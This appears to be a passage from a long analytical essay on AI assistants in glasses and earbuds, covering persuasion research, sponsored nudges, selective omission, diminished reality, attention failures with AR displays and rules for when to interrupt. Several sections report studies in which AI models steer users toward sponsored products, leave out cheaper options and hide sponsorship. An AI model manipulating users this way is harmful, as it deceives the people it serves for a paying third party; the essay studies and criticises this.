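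Other studies of personalisation have found different results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so an assistant that guesses wrongly about its wearer may be less persuasive than one that doesn't personalise.

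These results weaken Rosenberg's argument but don't refute it. They concern what a system knows about a person beforehand or learns from their replies, while Rosenberg worries about gaze, expression and pulse, which only Wei and colleagues tested, with 24 people. They also concern politics, where the same facts can persuade very different people. Taste matters more in choosing a novel, which may be why tailoring was associated with success in the book experiment. Researchers in the political studies chose the model's position in advance, so it could use personal information only to improve its argument. An assistant in glasses could also use that information to decide which product to mention, and when.

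The evidence does support the view that the influence objective is itself dangerous. The book chatbots redirected a third of choices without any sensors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and was also better at getting people to donate real money. A sponsor could therefore influence people a good deal without a loop, which limits what Rosenberg's proposed ban on such loops would achieve.

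Results about opinions may also be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted signatures on real petitions, which participants had to complete on a separate website with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for gaining signatures. One experiment compared only 15 versions and the other eight, so the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation between the effects on opinions and signatures, but there was no sign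 of a strong one. The effect of personalisation on actions might therefore be larger or smaller than its effect on opinions was in 2025.

In the petition study, the strategy that let the model choose among all the others during the conversation had the largest effect, 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best fixed strategy. The effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Likewise, when a wearer who likes coffee walks past a café, the assistant only needs to speak at the right moment, without changing any belief. However, participants in these studies were paid to keep talking, while a wearer can tell an assistant to be quiet.

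### Nudges in the wearer's own voice

*Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype whose main idea is timing. It uses a camera, a pair of Bluetooth headphones and a clone of the wearer's voice. The wearer first describes a goal and the person they would like to become. The camera then takes five pictures a second, and a vision-language model describes the scene from each batch of ten. A second model compares each description with the wearer's goal. When the situation changes, or at intervals while it stays the same, a third model decides whether to speak. The prototype speaks in the first person and in the cloned voice, as if the wearer were thinking aloud.

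In the researchers' main scenario, someone who wants to eat healthily reaches for a can of soda and hears their own voice say "My body deserves better than this." They reach for a chocolate bar instead, and the voice tells them to stick with the apples. When they pick up an apple, it congratulates them. The system, which watches the wearer's hand through a camera, follows Rosenberg's loop almost exactly, except that the wearer set the objective. A provider could replace that objective with a sponsor's without changing the rest of the system.

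The scenario is a demonstration, and the researchers report no test of whether Mirai changes what people eat. They measured only its response time, which averaged under a second across 100 interactions, excluding network delays. Their open questions include whether people would stop responding to the voice and whether hearing an idealised version of themselves would cause inner conflict.

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding et al., 2026) tested a related method with 28 participants. Every day for a week, they did crunches and held a wall-sit, a seated position with the back against a wall, for as long as they could. Ten first heard an encouraging message in a clone of their own voice, written to fit their answers to a daily questionnaire. Nine watched a video that put their face on a fitter person's body, and the other nine had neither.

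The voice had no significant effect on either exercise. Some participants found it funny or distracting, and several said it did not sound like them, a common reaction to recordings. With ten people in the group, the trial could have detected only a large effect. It also did not test Mirai's central idea, because the message played once, before the exercises, when nobody was yet tempted to give up.

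The video did better. The researchers followed 31 people for up to four weeks, 18 of them from the first trial, and compared the video with no video. In the final week, the video group's improvement since the first day was 31 percentage points greater than the other group's for the wall-sit and 28 points greater for crunches. The video group pulled ahead quickly, but from about the second week its rate of improvement slowed towards the other group's, and people reported losing interest in the repeated clips. Only 15 participants remained at the end, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

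He and colleagues measured what people did, as the book and petition experiments did, but their study was far smaller and its participants wanted to get fitter. Their results give no reason to think that people are especially swayed by a clone of their own voice. Rosenberg expects people to place extra trust in an assistant that imitates their voice or features, and wants regulators to ban such imitation. A better clone might still have that effect, particularly if it used only a trace of the wearer's voice and the wearer did not recognise it.

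### When is a nudge manipulation?

A nudge changes how options appear to people without removing any options. It is also manipulation if it deceives people or bypasses their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine for themselves. It also distinguishes the harm manipulation does by subverting people's judgement from the harm of any bad outcome it leads to.

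Suppose the traveller at the station has asked the assistant for help eating less sugar, and reaches for a can of cola at a kiosk. The assistant says that the can contains 35 grams of sugar and that the same shelf has sparkling water. This nudge is welcome because the traveller set the aim, the facts are true and relevant, and the traveller can confirm them with a glance at the shelf.

Suppose a drinks company pays the provider. The assistant gives the same warning about the cola, but recommends the company's sugar-free lemonade, which costs twice as much as the water. The advice is true, and it serves the traveller's goal because the lemonade contains no sugar. But the assistant picked the lemonade because of the payment, while the traveller assumes it did so for their benefit. The assistant relies on that false belief, so this is manipulation even if the traveller enjoys the drink. The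 outcome is mildly bad because the traveller has overpaid.

If the company also sells a cereal bar with 12 grams of sugar, the assistant might call it "a natural way to keep going" and remark that the nuts next to it are rather salty. Asking for help to eat less sugar would then lead the traveller to eat more, which is easy to condemn. The book experiment suggests that the assistant would speak warmly about the sponsor's product, show less enthusiasm for everything else, and rarely say anything false.

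Disclosure makes the lemonade example harder to judge. If the assistant says that the recommendation is sponsored, the traveller no longer holds the false belief, and many people would call the result ordinary advertising. But most shoppers who saw the "Sponsored" label still chose a sponsored book. They may have weighed the label and liked the book anyway, or they may have failed to connect the label with the chatbot's enthusiasm, in which case it gave the provider an excuse without helping them choose. One way to tell these cases apart is to explain afterwards exactly how the assistant chose, and ask whether the person would make the same choice again. When Salvi and colleagues did something like this, most people who had kept their book still kept it, but the share keeping it fell as much among those who had seen the labels as among those who had not. This suggests that at least some people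 had not learned from the labels what they learned from the explanation.

Besides sponsors, the traveller's own conflicting wishes complicate matters. The traveller might want the cola today, after a long journey, while still meaning to eat less sugar in general. An assistant can mention the goal once and leave the decision to the traveller. But if it repeats the reminder in the traveller's own voice until they stop reaching for the cola, it is enforcing last month's wish over today's, and it might wait until they are tired to do it. The traveller asked for help with sugar, but that request probably doesn't cover this kind of pressure.

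The traveller would find it hard to tell the honest recommendation from the paid one by listening. Both begin with the same true warning and end by suggesting a sugar-free drink. The clearest difference is that the paid assistant did not mention the cheaper bottle of water.

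## How would a wearer know that something was left out?

Usually the wearer would not know, because an omission leaves nothing to check. A traveller who is told that only one café is open can look across the hall to confirm it, but has no reason to look for a cheaper bottle of water that the assistant never mentioned. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the same point about AI summaries, where an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify".

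Simple set notation shows where the difficulty lies. Let S be the facts that the device's sensors received, D the facts that the assistant delivered, and R the facts that would have changed the wearer's belief or choice. The omissions that matter are the facts in both S and R that are missing from D:

O = (S ∩ R) \ D

The wearer can check each thing the assistant shows or tells them, which is how people catch false statements. To find an omission, someone has to compare what the assistant passed on with a record of the original sights and sounds, as an independent audit would, and then decide what the wearer should have received.

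A supplementing channel, such as clear lenses, gives the wearer a partial check, because the only omissions that stay hidden are those the wearer can't perceive and understand without the assistant's help. If the assistant mentions three of the eight products on a shelf, the wearer can look through the lenses and see the other five. A replacing channel, such as a pass-through headset, could erase those five, and the wearer would see a shelf with three products on it. While such a device is on, the wearer perceives nothing without the assistant's help, so everything the assistant leaves out stays hidden.

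Even when an assistant only adds to what wearers see and hear, they can often check little for omissions using their own senses. They can't see what is behind them, read print that is too small or understand announcements in an unfamiliar language, and a blind wearer can't check anything visual this way. Wearers will also check only if something prompts them to.

### Why people seldom look for the gap

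People with half the facts tend to feel as well informed as people with all of them. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The other groups each read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side.

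In one study, participants read an article about whether a school should merge, and some groups saw only the arguments for one side. All the groups rated their information as about equally adequate and felt equally competent to decide, but their recommendations were very different. About 55% of the fully informed group favoured merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against. The half-informed groups were also slightly more confident, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for the fully informed group. The school was hypothetical and the participants had no reason to distrust the article, but a wearer who relies on an assistant all day may not be much more suspicious.

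People are also too trusting when they know that the other side can withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A wearer gets such feedback only by discovering an omission later, for instance by meeting someone who caught the earlier train.

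*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that people correct for missing information when something alerts them to it. But in glasses or earbuds, the obvious source of that alert is the same assistant that left the information out.

### Objects removed from view

In the Vision Pro study, disguising a waste bin had much the same effect as removing it from view, since most participants concluded that the room had no bin.

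Researchers mostly develop diminished reality to help wearers concentrate. *FocusAdapt* (2026) reports experiments in which people arranged a room and assembled blocks amid high, partial or low clutter. With less clutter, they finished faster and found the work less mentally demanding, and in several subtasks they spent more of their time looking at relevant objects. But they wanted removal to be selective and under their own control, and they wanted to keep some objects that were irrelevant to the task but served a practical or personal purpose.

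Those requests point to a real problem, because things that are irrelevant to a task can still matter to the person doing it. Someone assembling blocks doesn't need a mug of hot tea for the task, but they do need to see it to avoid knocking it over.

In 2025 the Belgian software developer Stijn Spanhove built a prototype that blocks advertisements in the street. According to UploadVR, it ran on Snap Spectacles, a bulky developer kit, and combined the glasses' depth data with image analysis by Google's Gemini model in the cloud. A picture in heise online's *Ad blocker for real life* shows an advertising sign covered by a red rectangle with the words "bol. billboard". The article calls the idea technically charming and practically useless.

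The red rectangle shows the wearer where something is hidden and roughly what it is, and a curious wearer can lift the glasses to look. On a pass-through headset, the same program could paint matching brickwork over the sign, leaving no visible evidence that anything was hidden. Many wearers would probably prefer the brickwork, since a bright red block is harder to ignore than most advertisements.

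A visible cover also depends on an accurate label. If the model mistook a notice about a closed footbridge for an advertisement, the wearer would see a block marked "billboard" and walk on.

### Sounds filtered out

Removing a sound is easier to disguise than removing an object, because it leaves quiet or whatever else was audible, while software has to convincingly fill the hole that an erased object leaves in the picture.

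Ordinary noise-cancelling earbuds offer fairly coarse control, either reducing outside sound or letting it through. *Semantic Hearing* (Veluri, 2023) describes a research system that selects by type of sound. A neural network picks out the chosen sounds in real time, and the system plays them to both ears so that they still seem to come from the right direction. A wearer could block construction noise but still hear car horns, or block street chatter and listen to birds. The prototype also worked in new indoor and outdoor places.

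Earbuds set to keep only listed sounds remove everything else, including sounds the wearer didn't think of, while earbuds set to block listed sounds let everything else through. Someone who keeps only birdsong and car horns will miss a cyclist's shout, but someone who blocks only a drill will hear it. Both chose their own settings without making a decision about cyclists. A list of sounds to block is therefore safer in the street, although it lets in more noise.

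### Speech and scenes cut short

Leading models now leave out much more than they make up when they summarise. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, from customer-service chats to long meetings, and compared each summary with a list of key facts, about 15 per conversation on average. GPT-5 left out 18.3% of the key facts, while the conversations supported 96.4% of what it stated. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 29.6% of the key facts overall and 38.4% in meetings.

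Those were leading models in 2025. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on 508 questions about hospital patients, whose records often ran to hundreds of notes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 78% of the facts in answers that doctors had checked. In a sample of responses from across the models, 99.2% of the stated facts were true to the record.

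Brevity doesn't fully explain these gaps. More than half of the facts in Claude Opus 4.7's answers were absent from the reference answers, so the model had room for the missing facts but included others instead. An answer's length, accuracy and detail are therefore weak evidence that it is complete.

Doctors also disagree about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on old hospital summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include. They then listed the highest-ranked sentences that an AI-written summary did not cover. Two doctors reviewed ten candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 meaningful omissions per summary, but both agreed on only 2.84. The review included no decoy sentences to show how often doctors would confirm a false candidate, so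 the higher figure may be inflated. Even so, both doctors agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

Every omission rate depends on R, the set of facts that matter, and there is disagreement about what belongs in it. Zhou and colleagues had an AI model propose the key facts and had people decide the doubtful ones. Cahoon and colleagues found that models scored worse against a single reference answer than against several. An omission rate such as 22% therefore measures what was left out of somebody's list of facts, and the wearer's own list might be different.

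Live translation has a different pattern of errors. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters, 14 professionals and 12 advanced students, on translation from English into Chinese. In one part of an unscripted interview, the interpreters averaged 3.08 major omissions and 6.92 minor ones. The machines averaged 0.8 and 0.4, but they seriously distorted the meaning 12.8 times, compared with 4.04 for the interpreters.

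The interpreters differed in what they left out. In part of a prepared speech, the eight best performers dropped an average of 10.4 minor details and 1.5 major points, while the eight weakest dropped 19.3 minor details and 9.0 major points. The best interpreters mostly gave up details to protect the main message, though their professional duty to be complete limits how far they can do this.

None of the five systems showed who was speaking, which was an important omission. When one speaker said "thank you for having me" and the other replied "Not at all", one system merged the two remarks into a sentence thanking someone for not having the speaker attend in person. The system had received all the words but did not mark the change of speaker.

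Ding scored text on a screen, which can show every clause. A system that reads its translation aloud through an earbud has to keep up with the speaker, so it may need to shorten the translation and could then omit as much as human interpreters do.

Scene descriptions have improved. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) looks at cases in which a model recognises a relevant object but doesn't mention it. Older models did this much more often in one of two sets of pictures, while recent ones rarely did it in either. But one Gemini model still recognised a hospital ward and left it out of the description.

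*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that help blind people, counts it as a failure when an assistant omits critical information that is visible, or when it includes irrelevant content that makes the person listen for longer. The rule therefore can't be to leave nothing out, because that would make an assistant too slow to be useful to the blind people who depend on it.

### Requested, forced and paid omissions

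Some omissions are ones the wearer asked for, such as a muted drill or a covered billboard, and the main danger is that the filter removes more than the wearer meant. Others happen because time or space is limited. For example, an assistant can comfortably name only two or three cafés aloud, and the question is how it chose them. An omission can also serve someone other than the wearer, as when the assistant leaves out a cheap bottle of water because a drinks company pays the assistant's provider.

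To the wearer, an omission that a sponsor paid for looks the same as one made to keep the answer short. An assistant that names three of eight products has to leave out five anyway, and a sponsor only needs to influence which five. The need to be brief can explain the omission, and it is often the real reason.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, serve a sponsor. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel site with sponsorship deals. Given two comparable flights, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700, the models recommended the sponsored one in 46.9% of trials. In another test, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of trials, and in about 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the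 sponsorship.

When the customer made a short request to see a neutral comparison table first, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. On two older OpenAI models, they fell from 53% to zero. One likely reason is that a table shows both prices side by side, which makes an expensive recommendation hard to justify.

This remedy will probably work less well on a shelf of eight products. When there are only two flights, a comparison has to include both, but a table could compare three of the products and leave out the other five. Tables are also tiresome to listen to, so they would be of little use to a wearer whose glasses have no display.

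### Two standards for a fair selection

Suppose the traveller stops at a shop with eight sandwiches on the shelf and asks for something vegetarian under €6. The assistant names three, and the traveller buys the falafel.

| Sandwich | Price | Vegetarian | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | €4.50 | No | No |
| Tuna | €4.90 | No | No |
| Chicken | €5.40 | No | No |
| Grilled vegetable | €7.20 | Yes | No |
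| Cheese | €3.80 | Yes | No |
| Egg | €4.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Falafel | €5.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Mozzarella | €5.90 | Yes | Yes |

The assistant had good reason to leave out four of the five sandwiches it omitted, since three contain meat or fish and one costs too much. But it also left out the cheese sandwich, which met the request.

One possible standard is whether the wearer would have chosen differently with the missing information. Leaving out the cheese did no harm if the traveller dislikes it, but the omission changed the choice if the traveller would have bought it and saved €1.40. This standard fits the definition of selective omission and applies even when the wearer didn't know what to ask. For example, if the shelf had a sign about the maker's recall of the falafel, almost any buyer would have wanted to hear about it.

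The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the traveller would have chosen if told about the cheese sandwich. The assistant would have to predict it. An auditor could mention the sandwich to a random half of customers and compare what the two halves bought, but that would show only the average effect, not the effect on this traveller. The standard also rules out some omissions that wearers want. People may block advertisements because they would otherwise buy things, so a blocker that works well changes their choices by design. And an assistant that took money to hide the cheese sandwich would still meet the standard if the customer happened to dislike cheese.

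Alternatively, an auditor can check whether the selection followed the criteria the wearer stated, using a record of the request, the shelf and the answer, without guessing at anyone's preferences. This test allows omissions the wearer asked for, and it would catch an assistant that recommended the €7.20 sandwich without mentioning the cheaper ones.

But any three of the four suitable sandwiches would satisfy the traveller's request. If the mozzarella's maker pays for a mention, the assistant can include the mozzarella and leave out the cheapest sandwich, which makes the mozzarella look less expensive. To close this loophole, the provider must fix a rule for breaking ties in advance, such as lowest price first. The assistant could also say "four fit, and here are three", which takes about a second and tells the traveller that there is another option to ask about.

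An assistant can also influence the user's criteria. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. A sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. The model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after asking a neutral question about the shopper's needs, and in 70% after asking about features that favoured the sponsor. The targeted question left 12 shoppers worse off and none better off, although every choice stayed within the shopper's budget. Because the shoppers were simulated, the size of the effect in people is unknown. The method needs no false statement. In the sandwich shop, an assistant could ask "Would you like something Italian?" and then follow the answer faithfully.

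The criteria standard is the better everyday test if it covers the assistant's questions and tie-breaks as well as its final list. It still doesn't cover the recalled falafel, because the traveller mentioned only diet and price. For recalls, allergens and similar facts, the test has to be whether they would change an ordinary buyer's choice. That avoids predicting what this traveller would do, but someone still has to decide which facts qualify.

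## When does an assistant take attention that its wearer needs?

An assistant that reported every recall and every cheaper sandwich would leave out less, but each message would take attention that the wearer might need for something else. This matters most when something unexpected happens while the wearer is reading or listening to a message. Experiments with surgeons, pilots and drivers show that people in that position often miss things in plain view.

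### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness, which helped SwitchAR replace the wearer's view unnoticed, also happens without a headset. In the best-known demonstration, people watching a video counted the passes between players in white shirts, and about half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inattentional blindness from divided attention, in which people know that something might appear and keep some attention in reserve for it. For example, a wearer crossing a road expects cars but may not expect a cyclist on the wrong side.

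Text that floats in view saves the wearer from looking down, which is its main advantage over a phone. But people can look at something and still not notice it. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for abnormal growths, and 20 missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Putting the text close to a hazard may not help either. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews experiments with the gorilla video in which people were no more likely to notice the intruder when it passed close to the players they were watching. People seem to attend to objects and events, not to regions of space. They also missed more when the experimenters made the figures transparent and let them pass through one another, which is roughly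 how text looks on a see-through display.

### Surgeons, drivers and walkers

Hults and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Fifteen saw an AR overlay that outlined arteries and nerves, while 17 saw the plain camera picture. The researchers had left a screw in the model and draped the optic nerve into the sinus, which is a dangerous complication. Twelve of the 17 without the overlay noticed at least one of these, compared with one of the 15 with it. Nobody with the overlay noticed the misplaced nerve, although it traced the optic nerves.

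A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand repeats. The overlay also made the surgeons more accurate at the task, so they had good reason to like it. Hults and colleagues object that someone who spotted the screw might then have started looking for other oddities, which makes the exact rate of inattentional blindness uncertain, though a missed screw matters to the patient whatever the rate.

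Later studies suggest that users miss things largely because of the effort of following guidance, wherever it appears. In one study, nine of ten novices noticed a stray surgical clip without guidance, compared with four of ten with guidance on a separate screen and two to four of ten with various overlays. In another, 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab appeared at the edge of the picture. Overlays made little difference to whether they noticed it, but only three of the 39 people who had to count instrument movements did, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched.

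Pilots had the same trouble earlier with head-up displays, which project information into the forward view. In a small NASA study that de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe, two of eight pilots using one never noticed an aircraft taxiing onto their runway. In a larger simulator study, pilots reacted more slowly to an unexpected aircraft when symbols were in their forward view than when the same symbols were lower down.

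Research on cars shows a similar trade-off. Drivers in one study were more likely to hit a braking car ahead when the display was in the middle of the windscreen, but other studies found that this position helped drivers steer. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* argues that drivers probably miss more in real traffic than its participants did in the laboratory, because the participants had to report after every trial whether a shape had appeared, which kept them looking for one.

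Two studies found that drivers missed fewer hazards when an overlay drew a box around a pedestrian or a braking car. The boxes help only with hazards the system recognises, and a wearer who grew used to them might pay less attention to anything without one.

The evidence on walking is weaker. Many pedestrians in one study missed a clown riding a unicycle near their path, especially those talking on a phone. *Augmented reality for supporting the interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* tested AR signals outdoors, and some participants had trouble finding the markers they were supposed to look at or forgot to press a button when they felt safe to cross. The researchers suggest that AR may be more demanding in a cluttered real street than in virtual reality, but an unreliable button and incomplete instructions could also explain the results.

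The most relevant test of glasses is *AiGet* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant offers unrequested facts about the wearer's surroundings. Eighteen people used it for 40 sessions of walking, shopping, eating out and visiting museums. They received 1.26 messages a minute and rated the distraction at only 2.2 out of 7. That low rating is poor evidence that they noticed everything they needed to, because people usually don't know when they have missed something. An experimenter also accompanied them, and the researchers chose undemanding activities.

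The choice of display may also matter. *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality* reports that people missed fewer changes in a scene when the AR images reached only one eye. That favours one-eye displays such as Meta's, though people notice a change they are looking for more easily than something unexpected.

### When a voice covers other sounds

A voice in the ear leaves the eyes free, but it can interfere with hearing in two ways. It can mask another sound, making it physically harder to hear. It can also compete for the listener's attention when both sounds are perfectly audible.

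Masking is strongest between sounds of similar pitch, so an assistant's voice masks a companion's voice more than it masks the rumble of a lorry. A louder voice also masks more, and the assistant has to speak louder to be understood in a noisy street, where the wearer most needs to hear what is coming. Sealed earbuds let the assistant speak more quietly, but only by reducing the sound of the traffic.

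Turning the volume down does not solve the second problem. In listening experiments that began in the 1950s, people who heard two messages at once could follow one but missed much of the other. A wearer who tries to follow both the assistant and a friend has to switch between them and guess the words they missed, which is tiring even when it works. The wearer can reread a line of text after the friend has finished, but speech continues whether or not the wearer is following it.

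Speech is also slow. One of AiGet's messages, about a piece of the Berlin Wall on the participants' campus, is 52 words long. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, it takes about 20 seconds, and a walker covers nearly 30 metres in that time.

Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues argue in *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (2020) that a badly timed voice is much more disturbing than a phone notification, because people can leave a notification until it suits them. Their prototype, a talking robot for the home, moves and lights up before it speaks to give people time to prepare. Earbuds could play a soft tone for the same purpose. A display could replace the voice in noisy places, but most AI glasses in use don't have one, so their only quiet option is to say nothing.

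### Deciding when to interrupt

A proactive assistant should interrupt when the expected benefit of a message exceeds the cost of delivering it at that moment. Let p be the chance that the message changes what the wearer does, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost of the interruption. The assistant speaks if

p × B > C

Taking the wearer's attention annoys them and makes an accident more likely. If a is the annoyance, q is the extra chance of an accident and H is the harm the accident would do, then the total expected harm is C = a + q × H.

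Suppose the traveller is on an escalator at the station and the train has moved to another platform. There is a 90% chance that the traveller doesn't know, and telling them would save a 30-minute wait, so p × B is 27 minutes. The assistant also has a café tip with a 20% chance of saving five minutes of searching, so p × B for the tip is one minute. Any message causes annoyance equivalent to losing 0.1 minutes. On the escalator, it also adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a fall that would set the traveller back 3,000 minutes, or about two days.

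| Message | Place | Expected benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New platform | Escalator | 27 | 3.1 | Speak |
| Café tip | Escalator | 1 | 3.1 | Stay silent |
| Café tip | Bench | 1 | 0.1 | Speak |

The rule is still incomplete, because the assistant should also compare speaking now with speaking at the next safe moment. If the traveller will step off the escalator in 20 seconds and the news will still be worth 26 minutes then, waiting gives a net benefit of 25.9 minutes, compared with 23.9 for speaking now.

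The answer also depends heavily on q, which is hard to estimate. If the extra chance of a fall were one in 10,000, the expected loss on the escalator would drop to 0.4 minutes and the rule would allow the café tip. The surgical and driving experiments provide only part of the evidence needed to estimate q, because they measured how often people miss things rather than how often they get hurt.

Existing prototypes use simpler rules. Yuan and colleagues describe AiGet as weighing expected utility against interruption cost, but the formula that Cai and colleagues give has no cost in it:

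score = novelty × (fit with the wearer's interests + usefulness + unexpectedness)

A language model gives each factor a 0 or a 1. The system multiplies novelty by the sum of the other three factors and keeps only messages that score at least 2. A surprising fact about a spider lily, shown to someone who likes plants, scores 1 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 2 and passes. If the wearer already knows the fact, novelty is 0, so the score is 0. The score is the same whether the wearer is walking through a park or stepping off a kerb.

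AiGet limits interruptions by waiting at least 12 seconds between its automatic checks of the surroundings, offering no more than two facts at a time, and letting the wearer cancel or mute messages with a ring-shaped mouse. Wearers cancelled only about 4% of messages, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that the messages were acceptable. But wearers could also ignore a message without cancelling it, and at the end of a session they recalled an average of 7.1 new facts from the 54 messages they had received without asking.

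AiGet's messages can also be badly timed. The prototype took 8 to 12 seconds to produce a message, so a walker could be 11 to 17 metres further on when it arrived, perhaps at a crossing. Faster models will shorten that delay. AiGet can generate a message when the wearer looks at one spot for a second, which it treats as a sign of interest, even if the wearer is watching an approaching car. Cai and colleagues propose that future versions hold messages back when the wearer is crossing a road or rushing through a station.

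*Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how a message arrives. The prototype starts when the wearer pauses or fixes their gaze on something. It sends one camera image to an AI model, which judges, for instance, whether the wearer's hands are full or other people are present. A second step chooses what to offer, whether to present it as a small icon, a yes-or-no question or a list of options, and whether to use sound, pictures or both. If the wearer is rushing through a familiar supermarket, for example, it might ask aloud whether to read out the shopping list.

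The choices came from 40 people who described the help they would want in 48 everyday situations. They chose yes-or-no questions in 48% of cases under time pressure, compared with 36% overall. They chose icons in 40% of socially sensitive cases, compared with 22% overall. In 937 of 960 answers, they rated the help as at least slightly useful. But the researchers had asked them to think of something the assistant could do, so this does not show that people want to be interrupted that often.

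Ten people then tried the prototype and found it took less effort to use than an assistant they had to speak to. The test did not examine the prototype's timing, because participants tapped the headset when they were ready and an experimenter then started the system. The prototype also has no option to stay silent once triggered, because the model's instructions call for a suggestion. A person who pauses at a kerb to look for a gap in the traffic meets both conditions for triggering it.

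Timing is easier when the assistant knows the task. *Satori* (Li, Turakhia and colleagues, 2025) describes an AR guide that infers what the wearer is trying to do and what the next step is. In a test, 16 people rated its timing about as highly as that of guidance that professional designers prepared and a person operated. A walk through a station has far more possible next steps than a recipe or an assembly job, whose order a model can follow.

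### When usefulness means revenue

A provider can keep the same decision rule and change only what counts as a benefit. Suppose it replaces the traveller's saved minutes with its own expected income, and the café's commission is equivalent to 25 saved minutes. The café tip is now worth 0.2 × 25 = 5, which exceeds the 3.1 for interrupting the traveller on the escalator, so the assistant delivers it there. The platform change earns the provider nothing, so the assistant doesn't mention it on the escalator or even on the bench, where an interruption would do almost no harm.

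Engagement is a less obvious substitute, and a provider might adopt it in good faith because it is easy to measure. If the system counts a look at the display as a success, it will learn to prefer bright, moving messages at moments when the wearer can't help looking. A wearer who glances at a flashing coupon while stepping into the road produces the same signal as one who welcomes it. The system can also misjudge annoyance if it estimates it from cancelled messages. People on an escalator who are holding a handrail and a suitcase rarely cancel anything, so the system will rate the escalator as a very good place to interrupt them.

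AiGet's formula was meant for learning, but it could also let advertisements through because it does not require a message to be useful. An advertisement for a strange new coffee, shown to a coffee lover, would score 1 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 2 and pass. One participant in Cai and colleagues' study wanted a stricter standard and said that facts that were merely nice to have were not worth the effort. Miksik and colleagues expected spoken updates to become more common as advertisers found ways to get people to listen.

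Separating the two kinds of benefit would remove the worst of this problem. The provider could exclude payment and engagement from the decision to interrupt, and let the wearer set how much initiative the assistant takes. An auditor would still have to check how the system estimates usefulness, since a provider that earns a commission from the café could inflate its estimate of how much the traveller will enjoy it.

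### Limits measured in seconds

A fixed limit is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of usefulness. One model is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's voluntary 2013 guidelines for in-car displays, which recommend that a driver be able to complete a task with glances away from the road of about two seconds each and no more than twelve seconds in total.

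Providers could fairly easily apply the limit on total time to glasses. They could test how long people need to read or hear a message and shorten any that take too long. Twelve seconds of speech is about 30 words, so the message about the Berlin Wall would be too long. Two seconds of reading is roughly eight words, enough for "Platform changed to 9" but not for an explanation. An operating system could enforce such limits alongside rules against covering people or signs.

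The limit on single glances does not work for wearable displays, because it relies on a visible movement. A driver who looks down at a dashboard screen turns their eyes away from the road, and a camera can time how long they look away. A wearer reading floating text may be facing the road the whole time. An eye tracker might sometimes detect that the wearer's eyes have focused on the display instead of the street behind it. But even a correct measurement of gaze would not show what the wearer had noticed, because people can look at something without noticing it, as the radiologists did with the gorilla.

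The system could instead measure how long the text stays on the display. This would overestimate reading time when the wearer ignored the text and underestimate the distraction when the wearer kept thinking about it. Making text vanish after two seconds could also backfire, because people might hurry to finish it or wait for it to return.

The numbers suit drivers. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about 31 metres in two seconds, while a walker covers about three. A two-second limit is needlessly strict for someone sitting on a bench and may be too long for someone stepping off a kerb. A limit for each message also doesn't restrict the number of messages. An assistant could show a two-second message every 12 seconds, or five a minute, and comply each time, so a limit for glasses would also need to cap the total over each minute of walking.

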